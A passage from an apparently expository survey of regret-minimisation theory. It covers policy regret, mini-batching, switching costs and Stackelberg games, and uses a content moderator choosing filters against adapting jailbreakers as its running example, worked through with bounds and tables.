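*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that an opponent who remembers the learner's first policy can again force linear policy regret. It also shows that learning can be impractical even when the opponent's memory is short. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the current policy and always by the same rule. If that rule is arbitrary, trying one policy reveals nothing about how the opponent would react to another, even a nearly identical one, so the learner may have to try them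 all. With three filter settings, ten states and five moves per conversation, there are 3^50 policies, or about 7 × 10²³. Learning the opponent's full strategy after each conversation would not help in general, because that strategy is a reaction only to the policy the learner used.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is *consistent*, meaning that if two policies treat a given state the same way, the opponent makes the same choice there under both. If the opponent's memory is also limited, policy regret of order √T is possible. The two argue that self-interested opponents would behave consistently, since arbitrary reactions gain them nothing. But a jailbreaker who plans ahead might choose an opening message according to how strictly the filter treats the fifth message. Such a jailbreaker could act entirely in their own interest and still open differently against two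 policies that treat the opening identically.

*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) obtained the √T rate for a wide class of games with too many states to treat one by one. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) then obtained it for games in which the learner sees only part of the state, and proved that no algorithm can have a better dependence on T. One of the 2026 paper's motivating examples is a security system whose attackers probe it and adapt. The opponent's memory must be limited or fade over time, and a small change in the learner's policy must lead to a proportionally small change in the opponent's response.

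Smoothness rules out an attacker who always makes the best possible reply. If the moderator in the running example can't use both filters at once, the best attack is always from family 1 when Filter 1 runs 51% of the time, and always from family 2 when it runs 49% of the time. A small change in the moderator's probabilities therefore changes the attacks completely. A population of jailbreakers who respond slowly, or who disagree about which filter is more common, would better fit Arora's assumption. The algorithm also has to solve a planning problem that is computationally intractable in general, so for now these results show what a moderator could learn from the data more than how to learn it in practice.

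### What a comparison with fixed filters misses

Even a moderator with no policy regret may be doing badly, because the comparison covers only fixed filters. Return to the running example with all three options, and suppose that jailbreakers each day send an attack that yesterday's filter would have missed. If both filters ran together yesterday, they toss a coin to choose a family. Ignoring the first day, the results over 1,000 days are:

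| Moderator's schedule | Attacks that come | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 every day | Family 1 | 1,000 |
| Filter 2 every day | Family 2 | 1,000 |
| Both filters every day | A random mixture | 300 |
| Filter 1 and Filter 2 on alternate days | The family that today's filter stops | 0 |

The best fixed choice is to always run both filters, which loses 0.3 a day. A moderator who does this has zero policy regret but loses 300 more in total than one who alternates, whose policy regret is −300.

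Kim and colleagues split such a total into the quality of the choices and the effect of the history. Filter 1 or Filter 2 would have lost 1 each day if run throughout, so by that measure the alternating moderator's choices look 700 worse than running both filters together. But each filter faced attacks aimed at the other, which reduced the loss by 1,000. Switching can therefore help or hurt, depending on how attackers adapted to the previous filter.

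Alternating filters works only while jailbreakers target the previous day's filter. If they notice the pattern and start targeting the filter from two days ago, a moderator who keeps alternating loses 1 every day, while one who runs both filters still loses 0.3.

*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) uses a similar example to argue for a more demanding measure, *complete policy regret*, which compares the learner with every possible sequence of choices. The example has two actions, and an action incurs a loss of 1 if the learner also used it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A learner that always repeats one action has zero policy regret under the usual definition, but its complete policy regret is T − 1 because alternating would have incurred no loss.

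No algorithm can keep complete policy regret low in general, even if the adversary never reacts. The previous section's coin-toss game with two filters shows this, since some sequence of filters loses nothing in it. Fixing the rules in advance removes this problem because the moderator can then learn them, but learning may take far too long. Malik and colleagues construct a game that works like a combination lock, where the learner always loses 1 unless their last few choices match a secret sequence. With two actions to choose from, there are about a million possible sequences of 20 choices.

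They do obtain sublinear complete policy regret when an action's loss depends only on how many times the learner used it within a recent window. The alternating example has this form if the moderator uses only Filters 1 and 2. The assumption would also suit a filter that jailbreakers defeat more easily the more often they meet it, and that becomes effective again after a period out of use. But jailbreakers who keep notes would not lose their skill during that period, so the filter would recover only if the company had retrained it.

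## Attackers with limited memory

An adversary can make low policy regret impossible by punishing the moderator's first choice in every later round. Suppose instead that a filter stops affecting the losses m rounds after it last ran. Arora and colleagues proved that policy regret can then grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In their method, *mini-batching*, the moderator keeps each filter in place for a block of rounds and evaluates it by its average loss over that block.

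### Mini-batching

The method works with any algorithm that has low standard regret against adaptive adversaries. The moderator divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. Each block goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks a filter.
2. The moderator runs that filter for the whole block, and the algorithm gets no feedback in the meantime.
3. The moderator averages the block's losses and gives the algorithm that single number, as though the block had been one round.

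In the running example, suppose the jailbreakers send an attack each day that the previous day's filter would have missed. When Filter 1 replaces Filter 2, it loses nothing on its first day, because that day's attack exploits Filter 2's weakness. From the second day on, it loses 1 a day. A moderator who judged Filter 1 by its first day would badly overrate it. Over a ten-day block, its average loss is 0.9 a day, close to the 1 a day it would lose if it had been running all along. Running both filters together loses an average of 0.3 a day, so the algorithm comes to favour that option.

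Let R(J) be the algorithm's bound on standard regret over J rounds. The policy regret of the mini-batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The proof finds the three terms one at a time:

1. The algorithm makes one choice per block, so it plays about T/τ rounds of its own, and its standard regret on the block averages is at most R(T/τ). Each average stands for τ real rounds, which makes τR(T/τ) in total.
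2. Standard regret uses the secret comparison. In each block, an alternative filter y would at first face jailbreakers who are still reacting to the previous block's filter. After m rounds only y matters, and its losses are the same as if it had run from the beginning. The secret comparison can therefore be off by at most 1 in each of the first m rounds of a block. Over T/τ blocks, this comes to Tm/τ.
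3. If T is not a multiple of τ, the leftover rounds cost at most τ.

Longer blocks shrink the second term, since jailbreakers have fewer changes of filter to catch up with. But they increase the first, since the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, Arora and colleagues take R(J) = √(7JK ln K). The first term then grows like √(Tτ) and the second shrinks like T/τ, and if τ is proportional to T^(1/3), both are proportional to T^(2/3). With τ = (T / (7K ln K))^(1/3), the bound is

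(m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from smaller terms.

Even a moderator with full information can't simply replace Exp3 with Hedge here, because Hedge requires the loss each filter would have had over the whole block if jailbreakers had been reacting to it from the block's first round.

### Ten filters, a million rounds

For ten filters, the bound is about 5.44(m + 1)T^(2/3). For m = 1 and a million rounds, it is about 109,000, or 0.109 per round. Hedge's bound on standard regret for the same filters and number of rounds is 1,073.

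With m = 100, the formula gives 5.5 million, which is more than the moderator could lose. The theorem doesn't apply anyway, because the blocks are only 18 rounds long, which is shorter than the jailbreakers' memory. Arora and colleagues note that their algorithm can run without knowing m, but a moderator who ignores m may have to wait a long time for the guarantee. For m = 100, the bound doesn't fall below T until T reaches about 166 million rounds.

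Knowing m helps a great deal. Minimising the first two terms over τ gives blocks (2m)^(2/3) times as long as the published ones, and the bound becomes about 10.3 m^(1/3) T^(2/3). It now grows with the cube root of m. These are the figures for ten filters and a million rounds:

| Memory m | Bound with 18-round blocks | Best block length for this m | Bound with that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,000 | 29 | 103,000 |
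| 10 | 599,000 | 135 | 222,000 |
| 100 | none | 628 | 478,000 |
| 1,000 | none | 2,917 | more than a million |

For m = 100, the bound now falls below T at about 110,000 rounds instead of 166 million. But it still allows a regret of 478,000 in a million rounds, which is a very weak guarantee.

### Requests, updates and the calendar

Suppose each round is a weekly filter update and jailbreakers react only to this week's filter and last week's, so m = 1. Over a year, or 52 rounds, the retuned bound is 143, although the largest possible loss is 52. The moderator would have to keep making weekly updates for about 21 years before the bound fell below the largest possible loss over that period.

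Counting each request as a round does not solve this, because m is also a number of rounds, and "the jailbreaker" in the theory stands for everybody who sends attacks. A popular service gets a million requests a day, so 100 arrive in about nine seconds, and m = 100 would mean that a filter stops influencing attacks nine seconds after it last ran. If its influence lasts a week, m is 7 million. The year has 365 million rounds, and the bound is 2.75 per request, the same value as for weekly updates (143/52).

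The two agree because the retuned bound per round is about 10.3(m/T)^(1/3), so it depends only on the ratio of m to T. Measuring both in requests or both in weeks makes no difference, and neither does having more traffic. What counts is how long the moderator has been running compared with how long a past filter goes on influencing attacks:

| A past filter's influence lasts | Time until the bound is below 1 per round | Time until it is below 0.1 per round |
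|---|---|---|
| One minute | 18 hours | 2 years |
| One hour | 45 days | 124 years |
| One day | 3 years | 3,000 years |
| One week | 21 years | 21,000 years |

A single automated attack might be over within minutes, which would fit the top row. But a jailbreaker who spent last week studying the old filter will probably use what they learned on the new one, which belongs in the bottom row or below it. Even in the top row, if each missed jailbreak counts as 1, a regret of 0.1 per request allows 100,000 extra misses a day at a million requests a day.

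### Switching costs

These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might have a lower one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues set a limit on the possible improvement by studying *switching costs*. In their game, the adversary is oblivious except that it adds 1 to the moderator's loss whenever today's filter differs from yesterday's. This is a simple kind of memory with m = 1. In moderation, the added loss could represent the trouble each change causes customers whose software worked with the old filter.

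Their adversary needs only two filters. Filter 1's loss follows a random walk, changing each round by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. Filter 2's loss differs from Filter 1's by T^(−1/3) in every round, which is 0.01 for a million rounds. A coin toss before the game decides whether Filter 2 is better or worse throughout.

With bandit feedback, a moderator who stays with one filter sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether that filter is the better or the worse one. The moderator learns which is better only by switching, when the loss changes by one random step, plus 0.01 if the new filter is worse or minus 0.01 if it is better. Detecting a difference of 0.01 among steps of size 1 takes around (1/0.01)², or 10,000, switches, which add 10,000 to the regret. A moderator who switches far less often has to guess, and over a million rounds expects to lose about 0.01 × 1,000,000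 / 2 = 5,000. Either way, the regret is of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. The theorem's exact lower bound is T^(2/3)/40, which is only 250 for a million rounds.

The result depends on this random walk, which is contrived. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each filter's losses were independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret close to √T would be possible with only on the order of log log T switches. Real losses probably fall between these two cases. A wave of attacks raises the losses of all filters together, so a moderator who changes filter and then sees fewer misses can't tell whether the new filter is better or the wave has passed.

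With full information, switching costs do little harm because the moderator sees both losses without switching. The Follow the Lazy Leader algorithm keeps the regret and the expected number of switches at order √T.

An adversary with slightly more memory can take this advantage away. Each day it gives every filter the same loss, equal to what the moderator would have paid the day before in the game with switching costs. Seeing the losses of all the filters is then no help, because they are identical. The construction needs m = 2, since yesterday's payment depends on yesterday's filter and the one before it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open whether m = 1 would be enough with full information, and *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) proved that it is. With that gap filled, their table of the best possible rates looks like this, leaving out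 constants and logarithmic factors:

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of 1 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Longer but limited memory | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

For a million rounds, the three rates are 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also mention an algorithm that achieves √T regret against attackers with limited memory, but its user must learn after each round how the loss depends on the whole sequence of past filters. A moderator would need copies of the jailbreakers to learn this.

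### Keeping the losses between 0 and 1

The 2013 theorem has to let losses drift far outside the usual range of 0 to 1, because they follow an ordinary random walk, which is typically about 1,000 away from its starting point after a million steps. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves a similar lower bound without this drift.

The noise has to be linked across rounds without adding up to a large total. If it were independent from round to round, the moderator could run each filter for a long time, average its losses, and find the better one with very few switches.

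Their solution is a *multi-scale random walk*. Each round's value is an earlier round's value plus a random step. The earlier round's number is the current round's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Round 180, for example, is 10110100 in binary, so it builds on round 176, which is 10110000. In a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps. The adversary can therefore make the steps small enough that the losses usually stay between 0 and 1, and it sets any that don't to the nearer limit. Each switch also reveals little, because it falls between at most 20 rounds and the earlier rounds they build on.

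The resulting lower bound is K^(1/3)T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T). A switching cost of c instead of 1 multiplies the rate by c^(1/3), so changes that are eight times as disruptive roughly double the unavoidable regret. Dekel and colleagues also show that some loss sequences can make an algorithm with regret of order √T before switching costs, such as Exp3, switch almost in proportion to T. A moderator who chose an algorithm for its standard guarantee might therefore change filters constantly.

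For ten filters and a million rounds, however, the new lower bound is only 11. The coin-toss game described earlier, with two filters and no memory, forces a regret of about 400. Even the bound of T^(2/3)/40 exceeds the coin-toss bound only after about 17 million rounds. At a million rounds and m = 1, the best possible guarantee for ten filters could therefore be anywhere between a few hundred and 103,000. The theorems establish how regret grows in the long run, but they leave a very wide range of possible guarantees for any number of rounds a moderator is likely to plan for.

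Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact growth rate for oblivious losses with switching costs:

K^(1/3)T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3).

The lower and upper bounds now differ only by a constant. Since the rate is slightly below T^(2/3), holding one filter for a whole block is not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, where the two filters are easiest to compare. It also switches briefly to a randomly chosen filter, and is more likely to do so after a large loss.

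The improvement has no practical value for a moderator yet. The constant in Gan's upper bound is 310, so for ten filters and a million rounds the bound is larger than T. I calculate from the two formulas that Gan's bound would fall below the one for mini-batched Exp3 only after more than 10^200 rounds. The jailbreakers in Gan's model also never react to the filters, apart from the penalty for switching, whereas mini-batching covers any reaction that wears off within m rounds.

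### Do attackers forget?

Limited memory is still the usual assumption in research on policy regret. In the 2026 work on partially observable games, Arora assumes that the adversary's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. Because the function never changes, jailbreakers who meet the same filters in March and in October must respond the same way both times, even if someone discovered a new jailbreak in between. The 2012 theorem on mini-batching is more permissive because it lets the losses change over time for any reason, provided that filters from more than m rounds ago do not affect them. It therefore allows a jailbreak that someone would have found whichever filter was running, but not one that exists only because of last year's filter and still works.

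One group of researchers looked for attackers who really do forget. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, consider a hospital that audits how temporary staff use patient records, and a police chief who enforces speed limits in a tourist town. Each employee or tourist learns from what they see, then leaves, and a newcomer with no memory takes their place. The police chief's payoffs are as follows, with higher numbers better:

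| Police chief's choice | Drivers speed | Drivers keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy inspection | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Light inspection | 0.2 | 1 |

Light inspection earns more whatever the drivers do, so an algorithm with no standard regret ends up using it almost all the time. But suppose each tourist stays for seven days, drives carefully on the first, and speeds on the rest unless they have seen heavy inspection. Always choosing light inspection then earns an average of 0.31 a day, while heavy inspection on the first day and light inspection on the other six earns 0.96.

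Blocki and colleagues proved that a police chief can learn such a schedule without knowing what the tourists want. The regret per round is at most (m + 4√(N ln N)) / T^(1/4), where N is the number of strategies under comparison and m is how many past rounds the strategies and payoffs can depend on. With m = 7 and ten strategies, the bound is 0.83 per day after a million days. If the comparison included every way to choose today's inspection level from the levels of the last seven days, the algorithm would need to keep 2^128 separate weights. They also proved that, in general, no efficient algorithm can match the best strategy of this kind unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

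Some jailbreakers may resemble the tourists. They try a few prompts out of curiosity, give up, and tell nobody. They don't all arrive and leave on the same day, but this matters little for mini-batching. If everyone stays for at most a week and arrives knowing nothing about earlier filters, filters used more than a week ago don't affect today's attacks.

The comparison no longer holds once people leave notes. Blocki and colleagues considered giving the attacker a sliding window, in which she sees only the last m outcomes. They rejected the idea because she can take a special action every m rounds to remind herself of what happened at the start, which makes low regret impossible. Jailbreakers who keep reposting an old method do the same for one another. Each newcomer may read only this week's posts, but those can contain what somebody learned from the first filter. In Arora and colleagues'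 terms, these jailbreakers have unlimited memory, however briefly each person is involved.

The money-laundering paper *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* relies on a delay instead. Its launderers watch which accounts the regulator freezes, work out the detection threshold, and then split payments or change routes to stay below it. They can respond only δ periods after an intervention, and the paper takes this to limit their effective memory. It proves a bound on standard regret of order

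√(T|A| log |A|) + δT(1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of ways the launderers can adapt and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight older signals keep.

The second term grows in proportion to T. It comes to 0.047 per period, times an unstated constant, at the paper's estimates of a 2.8-period delay and γ = 0.87. Regret per period therefore doesn't tend to zero unless the regulator moves γ towards 1 as T grows. The term also increases with δ, so the guarantee gets worse as the launderers get slower, the opposite of what one would expect. But the last sum in the proof gives T(1 − γ)², without the δ.

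In a simulation with adapting launderers, the paper's method lost 1.2% of its detection score, while a fixed threshold lost 13.7%. But the test covered only two days of synthetic transactions, which is far too short to show whether launderers forget.

Some delays do limit memory. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues count an oblivious adversary whose losses reach the player m rounds late as a special case of an adversary with memory m. That delay affects what the player learns, since an oblivious adversary doesn't react to the player. Mini-batching needs the effect of old filters to end after m rounds, but the launderers' delay only postpones the effect of old interventions by δ periods. After any such delay, an adversary could still penalize the player's first choice in every remaining round.

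## Leader and follower: regret when attackers respond to the current filter

Policy regret is hard to control because old filters can keep influencing attacks. Much of the research on classifiers under attack avoids this problem by assuming that the people who send requests know which filter is running, adapt to it as well as they can, and ignore every earlier one. The interaction is then a *Stackelberg game*, a model that economists first used for competition between firms. The moderator is the leader and commits to a filter. The senders are the followers, who observe the filter and *best-respond*, meaning they choose whatever serves them best against it.

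In the game from the first section, the jailbreaker had to settle on an attack before the moderator drew a filter. Now the request comes second, so its content depends on the filter. Write ℓ(x, a) for the loss of filter x on request a, and rₜ(x) for what round t's sender would send if x were running. *Stackelberg regret* is

Σₜ ℓ(Xₜ, rₜ(Xₜ)) − minₓ Σₜ ℓ(x, rₜ(x)).

Standard regret uses rₜ(Xₜ) instead of rₜ(x) in the second sum, so it evaluates every alternative filter on requests that people wrote in response to the filter that ran.

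Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, call Stackelberg regret "a form of policy regret". The two are equal if senders respond only to the current filter and earlier filters don't affect who turns up, both of which the paper assumes. The second assumption fails when, for example, a strict filter drives biologists to another provider. In evaluating a more lenient filter, policy regret would include the biologists who would have stayed, but Stackelberg regret includes only the senders who actually came.

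### A worse filter that looks better

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, give an example in which standard regret points to the wrong filter. Their example is about spam, but it applies equally well to requests to an AI model. Each request has two features, numbers between 0 and 1. Filter h lets a request through if the features add up to at least 1. Filter h′ lets it through if the second feature is at most 0.25 plus half the first. Everyone, including people with harmless requests, wants to get through and can move their request a distance of up to 0.1. Moving a request doesn't change whether it is harmful.

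There are four kinds of request. The last four columns show whether the filter makes the right decision:

| Request | Features | Share | h on requests written for h | h′ on requests written for h′ | h′ on requests written for h | h on requests written for h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.4, 0.5 | 5% | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Harmful B | 0.6, 0.6 | 15% | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
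| Harmless C | 0.8, 0.9 | 5% | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Harmless D | 0.65, 0.3 | 75% | right | right | right | wrong |
| **Error rate** | | | **20%** | **25%** | **5%** | **90%** |

Request D accounts for most of the 90%. Its features add up to 0.95, just short of what h requires. Under h, the sender makes a small change and the request gets through. Under h′, the original gets through, so the sender leaves it alone and the moderator stores a version that h would block. The reverse happens with request B. It passes h unaltered, so a moderator running h stores a version that h′ would block, though the sender would have altered it under h′.

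Filter h is better, with a 20% error rate when in use, against 25% for h′. Suppose the moderator tests both filters each night on that day's stored requests. After a day of h, the error rates are 20% for h and 5% for h′. After a day of h′, they are 90% for h and 25% for h′. Filter h′ has the lower error rate in both tests, and Hedge, given these results, shifts to it. With the learning rate tuned for two filters and a million rounds, Hedge would run h only about 600 times.

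In fact, no sequence of choices keeps both kinds of regret low. If the moderator runs h in a fraction q of the rounds, the expected Stackelberg regret per round is 0.05(1 − q), because each use of h′ adds 5 percentage points of errors. The standard regret per round is 0.15q, because h′ looks 15 points better on every request written for h. Low Stackelberg regret needs q close to 1, and low standard regret needs q close to 0. Over a million rounds:

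| Moderator runs | Errors | Standard regret | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| h throughout | 200,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| h′ throughout | 250,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Each filter half the time | 225,000 | 75,000 | 25,000 |

The earlier conflict between standard and policy regret needed an adversary who remembered the last two rounds, but these senders remember nothing.

A moderator with less information can do better here, because the overnight test's data about the filter that did not run are misleading. Exp3 uses only the loss of the filter that ran, so it compares 20% with 25% and learns to prefer h. If the filters don't affect who turns up, the Exp3 bound from the previous section limits its Stackelberg regret to about 3,100 over the million rounds.

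The example also depends on harmless senders who adapt. If they always sent their original requests, h would block request D and err 95% of the time, while h′ would still err 25% of the time and do better on both kinds of regret. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which senders respond to each filter in the way that hurts it most. Stackelberg regret is then never higher than standard regret, so an algorithm with no standard regret has no Stackelberg regret either. The paper's one-line summary of this lemma reverses the implication. Jailbreakers who want only to get through meet the condition. The sender of request D does not, because the small change prevents a mistake by h. A programmer whose debugging question trips a cybersecurity filter will probably reword it, so moderators can't rule out a conflict between the two kinds of regret.

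### Attackers who can change only so much

Exp3 is enough when the moderator has two filters, but there are infinitely many linear filters, so the moderator can't try them all. Chen and colleagues address this by assuming that no one can move a request farther than δ.

A one-dimensional example shows why the limit helps. Suppose the filter blocks any request with a score above a threshold, and senders can shift their score by at most 0.05. If a request arrives with a score of 0.62, its original score was between 0.57 and 0.67, so under any threshold the sender could only have sent a score between 0.52 and 0.72. Any threshold below 0.52 would therefore have blocked the request, and any above 0.72 would have let it through, however the sender responded. The moderator can work this out without seeing the original score, and is uncertain only about thresholds from 0.52 to 0.72.

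The algorithm, GRINDER, applies this idea to linear filters with any number of features:

1. It starts with the whole set of filters as a single region.
2. It picks a region at random, favouring large regions with low estimated losses, and runs a random filter from it.
3. The request that arrives splits the regions into filters that would certainly have let it through, filters that would certainly have blocked it, and filters in between.
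4. The algorithm learns the losses of the first two groups from the request's true label, updates their weights, and repeats.

Chen and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg regret is at most of order √(T · ln(TV) · ln V), where V is the size of the whole set of filters divided by the size of the smallest region. If the smallest region is a millionth of the set, this upper bound over a million rounds is about 19,500 times an unstated constant. Their lower bound, for a similarly defined V, is about 290. The upper bound is uninformative if attackers can keep halving the smallest region, as in the earlier threshold example, because ln V then grows in proportion to T.

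Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, points out that the result doesn't need senders to best-respond, only to stay within the limit. This is an advantage because nobody knows exactly what jailbreakers are trying to maximise. But the moderator has to know the limit, δ, and for language it may be too large to be useful. A jailbreaker can rewrite a whole request and keep its purpose. If that can move a score from 0.9 to 0.2, a single request reveals very little about other thresholds. GRINDER beat Exp3 in all of Chen and colleagues' 1,000-round simulations, but its performance got worse as δ grew.

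The algorithm is also too slow for a deployed filter. Computing the sizes of the regions is intractable in general, and even if another program could do it efficiently, the running time over T rounds with d features would grow like T^d. That is 10¹² steps for two features and a million rounds, and a probe on a language model uses far more than two features.

### Attackers who pay for every change

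Dong and colleagues look for conditions under which the moderator can improve a filter in small steps. They assume that attackers give something up when they change a request, and that harmless senders don't change theirs.

Let β be the filter's list of weights and β·x the score of a request with features x, where a higher score means the request looks more harmless. Suppose an attacker changes the features to maximise the score minus a penalty of half the squared length of the change. The best response is to add β to the features, which raises the score from β·x to β·x + |β|². The increase is larger when the filter relies more on features that attackers can alter, because larger weights lead them to make larger changes.

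This new score is a convex function of β, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and so are the standard logistic and hinge losses based on it. A moderator who keeps adjusting the filter to reduce a convex loss can't get stuck at a filter that is only better than its neighbours. Dong and colleagues prove the same convexity for any convex cost that is positive for every change and is multiplied by c^r, with r above 1, when the change becomes c times as long.

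For harmless requests, the moderator can calculate how to adjust the filter to reduce its loss. It can't do this for attacks, because attackers would respond differently to a different filter, so it runs slightly perturbed filters and estimates the direction from their losses. With d features and T rounds, regret is of order √T if no senders are strategic and √d · T^(3/4) if a constant share are. Ignoring constants, the second figure is about 316,000 for a million rounds and 100 features. It shrinks with the fourth root of the attackers' share, so if one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, it falls to about 31,600.

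The assumptions about cost are the weak point. If cost is proportional to the size of the change, attackers do best either to change nothing or to change without limit. If some change is free and raises the score, there is no best response, and automated rewording is nearly free. The model also rewards attackers for every increase in the score, even after their request has passed the filter, whereas Chen and colleagues' attackers care only about getting past it. The regret is measured in logistic or hinge loss, not in the number of missed jailbreaks.

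### A known list of attackers

Research on physical security uses a different model, the *Stackelberg security game*. A defender with too few guards to cover every target publicly commits to protecting each with some probability. An attacker then picks the best target. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) lists real uses of such models, including airport passenger screening, the assignment of US air marshals to flights, and Coast Guard patrols.

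*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who doesn't know which attacker will come next. The defender knows in advance the finite set of possible attacker types and what each type wants, but they may arrive in any order.

To see how this makes learning possible, suppose a moderator can run an extra check in only one domain at a time. It checks biology with probability w and cybersecurity otherwise. A check stops every attack in its domain, and attacks in the other domain succeed. The moderator loses 1 from a successful biology attack and 0.2 from a successful cybersecurity attack. One type of attacker values success in biology at 1 and in cybersecurity at 0.5. Its expected gain is 1 − w from attacking biology and 0.5w from attacking cybersecurity, so it chooses biology if w is below 2/3.

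When w is just below 2/3, the moderator's expected loss is 0.33. Just above 2/3, the attacker switches to cybersecurity and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss is therefore not convex, and moving downhill in small steps may not find the best w. Suppose there is one other type of attacker, who values success in biology at 0.25 and in cybersecurity at 1, and who switches at w = 0.2. The two switching points divide the possible values of w into three intervals within which neither attacker changes target, so in each interval the loss is linear in w and lowest at one end. The moderator needs to consider only six values of w, one just inside each end of each interval, and can run Hedge on those. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most 947.

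Hedge needs the loss that each of the six values would have produced, given how the attacker would have responded to it. Stored traffic doesn't show those responses, but the moderator can calculate them from the list of types if it learns the attacker's type after each round. In Balcan and colleagues' setting, regret is of order √T when the defender learns the type. When the defender sees only the outcome, it has to set aside rounds for exploration, and regret is of order T^(2/3).

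The difficulty for moderators is that someone who invents a new kind of jailbreak may be a type that isn't on the list, and the calculated responses for that person would then be wrong.

### Side information and surges

Moderators often know something about a request before they choose how strictly to filter it, such as the account's age or whether the model can use a code interpreter. Harris and colleagues add this side information to the game. The moderator is now compared with the best rule for choosing a strategy from the side information, a much harder benchmark than one fixed strategy.

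If an adversary controls both the side information and the order of attackers, regret can grow linearly. The proof uses the halving game again. Here the unknown threshold could be the account age that separates two types of attacker. But sublinear regret is possible if either the side information or the attacker's type is drawn independently each round from a fixed distribution. When the side information is drawn this way, with K attacker types and full feedback, the rate is √(KT ln T). For five types and a million rounds, that is about 8,300, ignoring the constant factor.

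Harris and colleagues' regret rate with bandit feedback was about T^(2/3). Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) lowered it to about √T in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*. Their algorithm treats choosing a strategy as choosing a list of payoffs, one for each possible situation, and uses existing methods for learning linear functions.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to assume that the side information predicts the attacker. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2026), Balcan, Fragkia and Harris assume that an unknown rule predicts the attacker exactly from the side information, and that the moderator has a set of candidate rules that includes the right one. They name AI safety as a motivation, since different attacks may be practical in different domains.

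Suppose three attacker types each use a different kind of account, and the moderator doesn't know which type uses which. Each type needs its own filter, and the wrong filter loses 1. When the first kind of account appears, the moderator picks one of the three filters at random, loses 2/3 on average, and then learns the type. For the second kind of account, two types remain possible, so the average loss is 1/2. For the third, only one type remains, so there is no loss. The total regret is 7/6, no matter how long the game lasts. The paper defines a *Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension* that generalises this calculation, and proves that it equals the lowest regret that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee. It can be far smaller than the ordinary Littlestone dimension, which counts wrong predictions of the type. In one example, the moderator can't learn the type but doesn't need to, because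 the types it can't tell apart call for the same strategy.

All these models have one attacker per round, but many people may use a jailbreak at once when it becomes public. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks change adversarially from round to round, up to fixed limits. They prove a regret bound of order √T even if the defender sees only the combined outcome, and show that no algorithm can have a better dependence on T. The defender must still know every type's preferences and solve an integer program to find its strategy.

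Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best of these rates are:

| What the moderator can assume | Learns the attackers' types afterwards | Sees only the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Known types, in any order and number | √T | √T |
| Side information, with either it or the types random | √T | √T |
| Side information and types both adversarial | T | T |
| Side information that predicts the type by a rule from a learnable set | Constant | – |

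Where the table gives √T or a constant, regret grows more slowly than the T^(2/3) for attackers with a memory of one round, because here a filter stops influencing attackers as soon as the moderator replaces it.

### Who leads?

So far, the moderator has always moved first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to tailor their emails to it, and its owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter has already adapted to most of the emails it receives. The spammers then do best to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted, so they lead and the owner follows.

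In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading and can be better. In the running example, a moderator who leads loses at least 0.3 per round, and reaches that minimum by running both filters together. A moderator who knew which family of attack was coming could run the one filter that stops it and lose nothing.

Both sides can prefer that the attackers lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this for a company that predicts people's outcomes by linear regression, when people can raise their predicted outcome by shifting their features by up to 2 units. If the true weights have length 1 and the company leads, people shift by the full 2 units, the company's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum, and people gain 0.4. If people lead instead, they shift by only 1 unit, because the company would respond to a larger shift by giving the features less weight. The company's excess loss falls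 to 0.25, and people gain 0.5.

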